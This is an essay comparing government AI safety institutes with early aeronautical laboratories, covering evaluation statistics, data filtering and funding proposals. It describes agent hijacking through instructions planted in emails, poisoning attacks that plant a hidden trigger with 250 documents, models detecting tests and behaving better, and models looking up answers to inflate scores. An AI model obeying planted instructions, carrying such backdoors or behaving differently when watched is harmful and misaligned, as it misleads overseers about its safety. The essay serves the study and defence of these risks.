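The network's members tested this problem in their first joint exercise, in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on working in several languages, and on whether its answers stayed faithful to a given text. They found that small differences in method, and technical changes that let a model run on less computing power, could change the results. In 2025 the network held a second exercise, on language, and a third, on agents. The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so they did not produce a safety ranking of models.

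In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US institute tested whether an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be hijacked. Hijacking means planting instructions in an email or web page so that an agent reading it does something its user never asked for. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, so a developer who had used only the standard test would have thought the agent fairly safe. After testers from both institutes wrote new attacks for this model, the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time.

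The staff also repeated a set of attacks 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent when they counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always work. The smaller rise means that attacks almost never worked on some tasks but soon worked on others.

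This pattern affects how confident a developer can be in an average. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks 10 times each, always solving the same 60 and never the other 40. Its score is 60 percent. If the developer treats the 1,000 attempts as independent, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4/1,000) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. But the developer has learned about only 100 tasks. For predicting the score on other tasks of the same kind, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points. With the first figure, a rival model that scored 65 percent on a separate set of similar tasks would look clearly better. With the second, it would not.

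NIST's guidance document AI 800-3 advises evaluators to state the statistical model behind their analysis. The network has published a list of good practices and open questions for automated tests (NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*). Developers can apply both to tests they already run.

Even careful analysis cannot make a test reliable if its questions were in the model's training data. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models on data only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the questions secret makes the score more trustworthy, but it also prevents developers from examining individual questions to find out what went wrong.

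### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Some of UK AISI's research changes how a model is made and measures the effect, which can show developers what to do differently. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony et al., 2025) tests whether a developer can keep a model from learning about biological weapons by removing the relevant documents before training. It was a joint project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford.

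This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies usually train a model on data that includes dangerous information, then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with a copy of the model can remove those refusals with a little extra training, called fine-tuning, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on the unfiltered text and others on filtered versions of it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. To filter the text, they used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions they then used a small language model to choose which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

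The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on tests of the dangerous subjects and about the same on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

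A developer could adopt the method at little cost, but only before training begins. A filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool, so the developer would need other safeguards. The 300 million tokens used in the tests are only about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion used in training, so the tests do not show how the models would stand up to an attacker with far more text and computing power. They also do not show whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the remaining text.

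Developers were already filtering their training data when *Deep Ignorance* appeared. OpenAI had released its gpt-oss open-weight models a few days earlier and said it had filtered their training data with filters first made for GPT-4o, so the paper cannot have prompted that decision. *Deep Ignorance* added public evidence of how well filtering works, along with models that other researchers can download and attack.

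### Two hundred and fifty documents

Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied a different risk in the training data. Models learn from text on the public internet, where an attacker could plant documents that teach a model to behave badly whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

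Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after the chosen phrase. Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure. Each model received about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so larger models received more. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

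In the largest models, 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens. Taking the same number for every size gives their share of the training text:

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share of 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Attacks with 100 poisoned documents did not work reliably, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker instead had to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, the 13-billion-parameter model would require about 155,000 documents of the same length.

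Given this result, developers should not rely on the amount of clean text for protection. The number of poisoned documents that get past a filter matters, even if the filter misses only one in a million. Developers also have reason to test finished models for hidden triggers and to keep records of where their text came from.

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are much larger. The researchers did not know whether the pattern would continue in larger models, or whether it would hold for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure software. But the experiment covered a wider range of model sizes than *Deep Ignorance*, so developers have some basis for extending the result. Anthropic took part in the study and knew the result from the start, but no developer appears to have publicly described changing its training because of it.

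### Templates for a safety argument

The institutes also advise developers on how to decide whether their safeguards are good enough. UK AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) divides the work into five steps, and a template gives the developer questions to answer at each one:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. It describes the safeguards it plans to use.
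3. It gathers evidence that they work, including attacks by skilled testers.
4. It plans how to check them again after release.
5. It explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The first step is easy to skip, but the others mean little without it. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours may be acceptable if the developer only wants to stop casual misuse, but it would be a serious failure if the goal was to stop a trained team.

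A safety case is a document that makes a similar argument for a whole model, linking a main claim about safety to the evidence for it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous in cyber attacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model, chooses test tasks that represent each one, and shows that the model fails them.

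GPT-4o's average of 1.7 steps out of 32 could support such an argument. Mythos Preview's three complete runs would rule it out, and the developer would have to argue from its safeguards instead. That is harder, because safeguards that resist one group of testers may still fail against another. In November 2026, UK AISI's directors warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, as reported in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

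There is little evidence that developers use these templates. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers described how their tests of stealth and self-reasoning could support a safety case that a model cannot yet scheme against its developers. The form is similar to the British template, but the idea of safety cases for AI was already circulating, so the similarity does not prove that the template influenced them.

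More guidance is on the way. In February 2026 CAISI began work on standards for AI agents, and its priorities include industry-led standards and research on agents' security and identity (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*). At the end of November the British prime minister asked developers to work with UK AISI on new international standards (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). Companies can refuse this request, as they can the access agreements.

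## How far the aeronautical comparison holds for AI

In 1934 an aircraft maker could use an NACA airfoil without showing the laboratory any of its own drawings. An AI company usually has to submit a model to a government institute before the institute can tell it anything specific about that model. The institutes' general publications, such as Inspect and the study of poisoned training data, are closer to what the NACA gave manufacturers.

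### Who has compared AI with aviation

Writers on AI safety often draw on aviation, but mostly on how the industry manages safety today. Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, studied how competition has affected AI research in the aviation industry. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites aviation's mandatory incident reports, which companies and authorities share with each other, as a model for AI. *Look to the Skies* recommends the United Nations' civil aviation agency as a model for governing AI worldwide.

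O'Connor's *The Right Stuff for AI* comes closer to laboratory work. O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, suggests that AI testers work as flight testers do, beginning in conditions where they trust the design and moving step by step towards its limits. He concedes that an AI system can respond differently to the same input. He also says nobody yet knows whether AI is inherently harder to test than aircraft or whether testers simply lack the instruments and decades of experience.

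*R²AI* (2025) proposes a "Safety Wind Tunnel", a simulated environment in which testers would repeatedly attack a model and measure how well it resists and recovers. The name fits because the tests are repeatable, but designers can make little use of wind tunnel results without a rule for applying them to a full-size aircraft.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare AI today with aviation before aerodynamic theory. They argue that flight became predictable engineering only when theory explained the measurements, and that AI researchers should study how training produces a model's behaviour instead of patching the finished model. Prandtl's conversion formula supports their argument. But Durand and Lesley's propeller curves helped designers for years while propeller theory still gave poor predictions, so Biderman and colleagues probably underrate how useful measurements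 can be before a theory explains them.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of the NACA with today's AI safety institutes, so critics have not yet tested the argument that follows.

### From a small model to a large one

Aeronautical engineers could apply a test of a small wing to a large one because the coefficients divided out size and speed, and the Reynolds number told them when two flows were alike. AI developers have scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of small training runs. The most reliable ones predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A simple version is

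L = E + k/C^a

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation used in training, and E, k and *a* are constants. Suppose that each tenfold increase in C cuts L − E by 30 percent. A small run in which L − E is 0.60 then predicts about 0.21 for a run with a thousand times the computation. Companies use such forecasts to plan expensive training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong.

According to Biderman and colleagues, researchers have extended these predictions to some standard tests, but predicting safety-relevant behaviour remains hard, partly because a small error in predicting a smoothly changing quantity can become a large error in predicting the behaviour that matters. In a 32-step attack, like the one in UK AISI's simulated network, a model with a 90 percent chance of success at each step would complete the attack 3 percent of the time, if the steps are independent.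 With a 95 percent chance at each step, it would complete the attack 19 percent of the time. An error of five percentage points in the forecast per-step success rate would therefore change the forecast for the whole attack by a factor of almost six.

Researchers have become somewhat better at predicting whether a model will memorise sensitive text from its training data, which developers want to know in advance. Biderman and colleagues report that checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, predict this better than smaller models that have finished training. The aeronautical equivalent would be learning more from a half-built aircraft than from a scale model in a wind tunnel. This puts a public laboratory that can afford to train only small models at a disadvantage, because the company has the checkpoints.

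Langley's engineers raised the Reynolds number of a small wing by compressing the air. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to let it work for longer. On UK AISI's simulated network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when given ten times as many tokens. If another tenfold increase had the same effect, Opus 4.6 would match what Claude Mythos Preview did with a tenth as many tokens. Testers could then preview what a stronger model will do with an ordinary token budget by giving a weaker model a much larger one.

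That extrapolation rests on two points, however. Unlike two wings with equal Reynolds numbers, two models with the same score may fail at different steps and refuse different requests.

The best evidence that a safety result can transfer comes from the poisoning study, in which the number of documents an attacker needed hardly changed as the models grew. A developer can apply that number to a model of another size, much as an engineer applies a lift coefficient to a wing of another size. Unlike the engineer, though, the developer has no similarity law for predicting where the number will stop holding.

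### Models that react to the test

Unlike a wing in a wind tunnel, a language model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The model processes everything in its instructions and surroundings, so it may pick up signs such as an implausible company name or a temptation that is too convenient. If it behaves better when it detects these signs, the test makes it look safer than it is.

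Wind tunnels also disturbed the objects tested in them. AI testers can copy the method NACA staff used to measure the effect of the support struts. They can run the same task twice, once in its usual form and once with as few signs of a test as possible, and compare the model's behaviour.

A correction is harder to apply to AI, though. Suppose that a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks, that it recognises a share *q* of its tests, and that it always behaves well in those. The tester then measures a rate of

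0.05 × (1 − q)

If the model recognises 80 percent of its tests, the tester sees misbehaviour in 1 percent of all tests and must multiply by 5 to find the true rate. If the model recognises 95 percent, the tester sees misbehaviour in 0.25 percent and must multiply by 20. The more tests a model recognises, the more the estimate depends on knowing *q* exactly.

The tunnel's turbulence factor of 2.6 was uncertain too, but it described the airstream, so engineers could measure it with a sphere and use it for many wings. The share *q* depends on the model as well as the test, so testers would have to measure it again for every new model. Testers also can't remove signs they haven't thought of.

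Models can also inflate their test scores. The ones that CAISI caught looking up answers seemed more capable than they were, so a score is not a safe upper or lower limit on what a model can do. Aeronautical engineers had nothing like this to check for. A pitted leading edge could spoil a reading, but no more often on the tests that mattered most.

### How long a result lasts

*The Story of Airplane Wings* (2020) credits the NACA's Report 460 with setting the industry's standard for several decades. The report's drag figures needed correction within six years, but the shape of the NACA 2412 airfoil stayed the same, so designers could keep using it with the corrected figures. AI companies, however, replace their models, and researchers can learn little about a new model from a test of the old one.

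Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities double every 7 months in software development and every 5 months in cybersecurity. Suppose an institute writes a cybersecurity test whose hardest task is 16 times as demanding as anything current models can do. After four doublings, or 20 months, the strongest models could complete every task, and their scores would no longer show which was more capable.

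UK AISI's simulated company network went out of date as a test at about that rate. The oldest model in AISI's comparison dated from August 2024, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview sometimes completed the whole attack. Part of the progress came from a larger token budget, but once a model sometimes completes the attack, the test cannot measure how much further the next model could go.

Publishing a test can also reduce how long it stays useful. The NACA could publish an airfoil's lift curve without changing how the airfoil performed, but if an institute publishes its test questions and answers, they may end up in the next model's training data. NIST's new platform avoids this by keeping its questions private.

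Methods stay useful longer than scores. Developers have used Inspect on many models since 2024, and the formula for the uncertainty of an average will work for future models. Results about training, such as the effect of removing dangerous documents, may also apply to new models. In this respect they resemble Prandtl's conversion formula more than the airfoil tables.

A good method can still measure something that turns out not to matter. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what an airworthiness standard should. Farnborough had a milder version of this problem. It measured and improved stability for reconnaissance, but air combat later made pilots want something else.

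### Who owns the equipment

Aircraft manufacturers needed Langley's large wind tunnels, but AI companies do not need a government's computers. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that most of the researchers who could evaluate the strongest systems work for the companies that build them.

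Governments also struggle to hire those researchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice the US government's usual pay limit, and senior researchers five times the limit or more. Langley's engineers had a better reason to stay, since few other places in the world had equipment as good.

University researchers have even less equipment. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* reported in early 2024 that Stanford had several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a shared resource that lends researchers computing power and data. NSF says the resource has supported more than 600 projects, and Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*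 (2026) describes a new operations center for it. The resource's planners put its full cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. However, computing power does not give researchers access to a company's unreleased model.

Testing needs far less computing power than training. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that a public body could evaluate frontier models with 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B, so even the larger testing cluster would be about 3 percent of that size. A government can easily afford the chips. But it lacks the weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, and companies decide whether to share them.

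The NACA also started with almost nothing, but it quickly became an independent research institution, according to NASA's *The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics*. Money and congressional support were enough for that growth because the NACA could build a wind tunnel and carve its own airfoils without a manufacturer's permission. An AI institute could grow just as fast and still depend on AI companies for the models it most needs to test.

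### Which safety results sell

Manufacturers adopted the NACA cowling because it made their aircraft faster, and customers would pay for speed. Some safety results similarly make AI products more attractive to customers, who don't want an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email or misspends their money. The Federation of American Scientists adds that jailbreaks can lead to lawsuits and reputational damage for companies that use a model. CAISI's research on hijacked agents therefore has commercial value, and OpenAI had good reason to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent quickly.

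Other results can reduce a developer's sales. If a test shows that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company may have to delay the model or restrict its use, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* warns that companies in a hurry can neglect protection against real risks, and cites DeepSeek as a possible example. The Federation of American Scientists also expects the market to underfund experimental research with no immediate commercial use.

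Aeronautical laboratories also worked on safety, but aircraft manufacturers' interests were closer to the public's than AI companies' are. A pilot who could not recover from a spin was flying the manufacturer's own product, so British manufacturers voluntarily asked the spinning panel for design rules. The victims of a cyber attack, however, may never have dealt with the company whose AI model the attacker used.

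Even when customers complain, a company can often satisfy them with a superficial fix. Biderman and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place. An aircraft manufacturer could not hide a wing's drag in this way, because customers could time the aircraft in flight.

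The RAE's role in certifying aircraft made firms pay attention even to results that did not help sales. UK AISI and CAISI have no comparable power over AI companies. They can expect developers to adopt research on hijacking and reliability, but developers are much less likely to adopt research that mainly protects outsiders.

### What a public laboratory could measure

Proposals for large public AI laboratories in the United States are older than today's chatbots. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) recommended laboratories with roughly 50 permanent AI researchers and 100 to 200 engineers each. Each would spend about $100 million a year on research for several decades. Three later proposals pay more attention to dangerous or unreliable models:

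| Proposal | What it would let a public body measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan Project" for AI safety | Models larger than companies would find it profitable to train | Several billion dollars for training |
| Enlarged CAISI ("CAISI+") | The internal workings of companies' models, and tests that use secret data | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year |
| National AI Laboratory | How well tests predict performance in real use, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks and poisoned data | A few tens of millions of dollars a year for a pilot |

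The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) is the most ambitious proposal. It would compel the leading companies to work together on safety and to train the riskiest models in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. Researchers there could deliberately train models to behave badly and study very powerful models years before they became commercially worthwhile.

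The essay's upper estimate for the cost of training GPT-4 is $200 million, so $5 billion would have paid for 25 such training runs. Companies have since made it more expensive to stay ahead. By the time of the CAISI+ proposal, xAI had a cluster of 200,000 chips, more than 12 times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B.

The essay concedes that such a project could itself create a dangerous superintelligence, but argues that it would be better to find out under controlled conditions. The aeronautical comparison is weakest here. A bad wing could break the measuring balance in a wind tunnel, but it could not escape the tunnel. The essay's proposal relies on the isolated data centre to contain a model whose abilities nobody has measured.

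Critics also object to the name. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (Coral) calls them counterproductive and recommends the Human Genome Project as a model instead. *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* (Homeland Security News Wire) points out that states developed nuclear technology, which made it easier to control than a technology in private hands. The 2023 essay reflects that difference in calling for the government to compel the companies, but Congress would have to grant that power.

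CAISI+ would study models that companies have already built. Its staff could examine the weights directly and run tests with secret data on subjects such as nuclear weapons design. For this work, it would need a building secure enough to stop foreign governments from stealing the weights. The Federation of American Scientists admits that without one, the center could not safely hold the models and its evaluations would be severely limited.

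Setting it up and running it for five years would cost between about $490 million and $1.05 billion. The setup alone would cost 15 to 27 times CAISI's annual budget. By comparison, the Full-Scale Tunnel at Langley cost only a little more than the NACA received in 1929.

More money would not restore CAISI's independence or its freedom to publish. The director of CAISI+ would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, which might help in an emergency, but a body so close to the White House could learn a great deal about models and still tell developers little. Göttingen's later history is a warning, since the Air Ministry gave it far better equipment but closed it to foreigners. Fist and colleagues want the government to understand AI better without creating a regulator that others could easily misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

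An outside organisation would run the National AI Laboratory for the Department of Commerce, much as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. This would let the laboratory pay higher salaries than the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that some similar centres have drifted from their original purpose or suffered from micromanagement. The laboratory would support American AI exports while testing American models, a conflict of interest that recalls the British manufacturers' complaint about Farnborough in 1916.

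Similar centers have taken about 18 months to set up. If cyber capabilities keep doubling every five months, they will grow about twelvefold in that time, so tests designed at the start might be too easy by the time the center opens.

Delay would do less harm to research on transfer, which is the most useful thing the laboratory could do for developers. Its staff could train families of small models that differ in one respect at a time, as Durand and Lesley did with propellers, and check which results hold as the models grow. The pilot could afford this work and would not have to wait for any company to share its weights. It would still need a company's help to find out whether the results also hold for the largest models.
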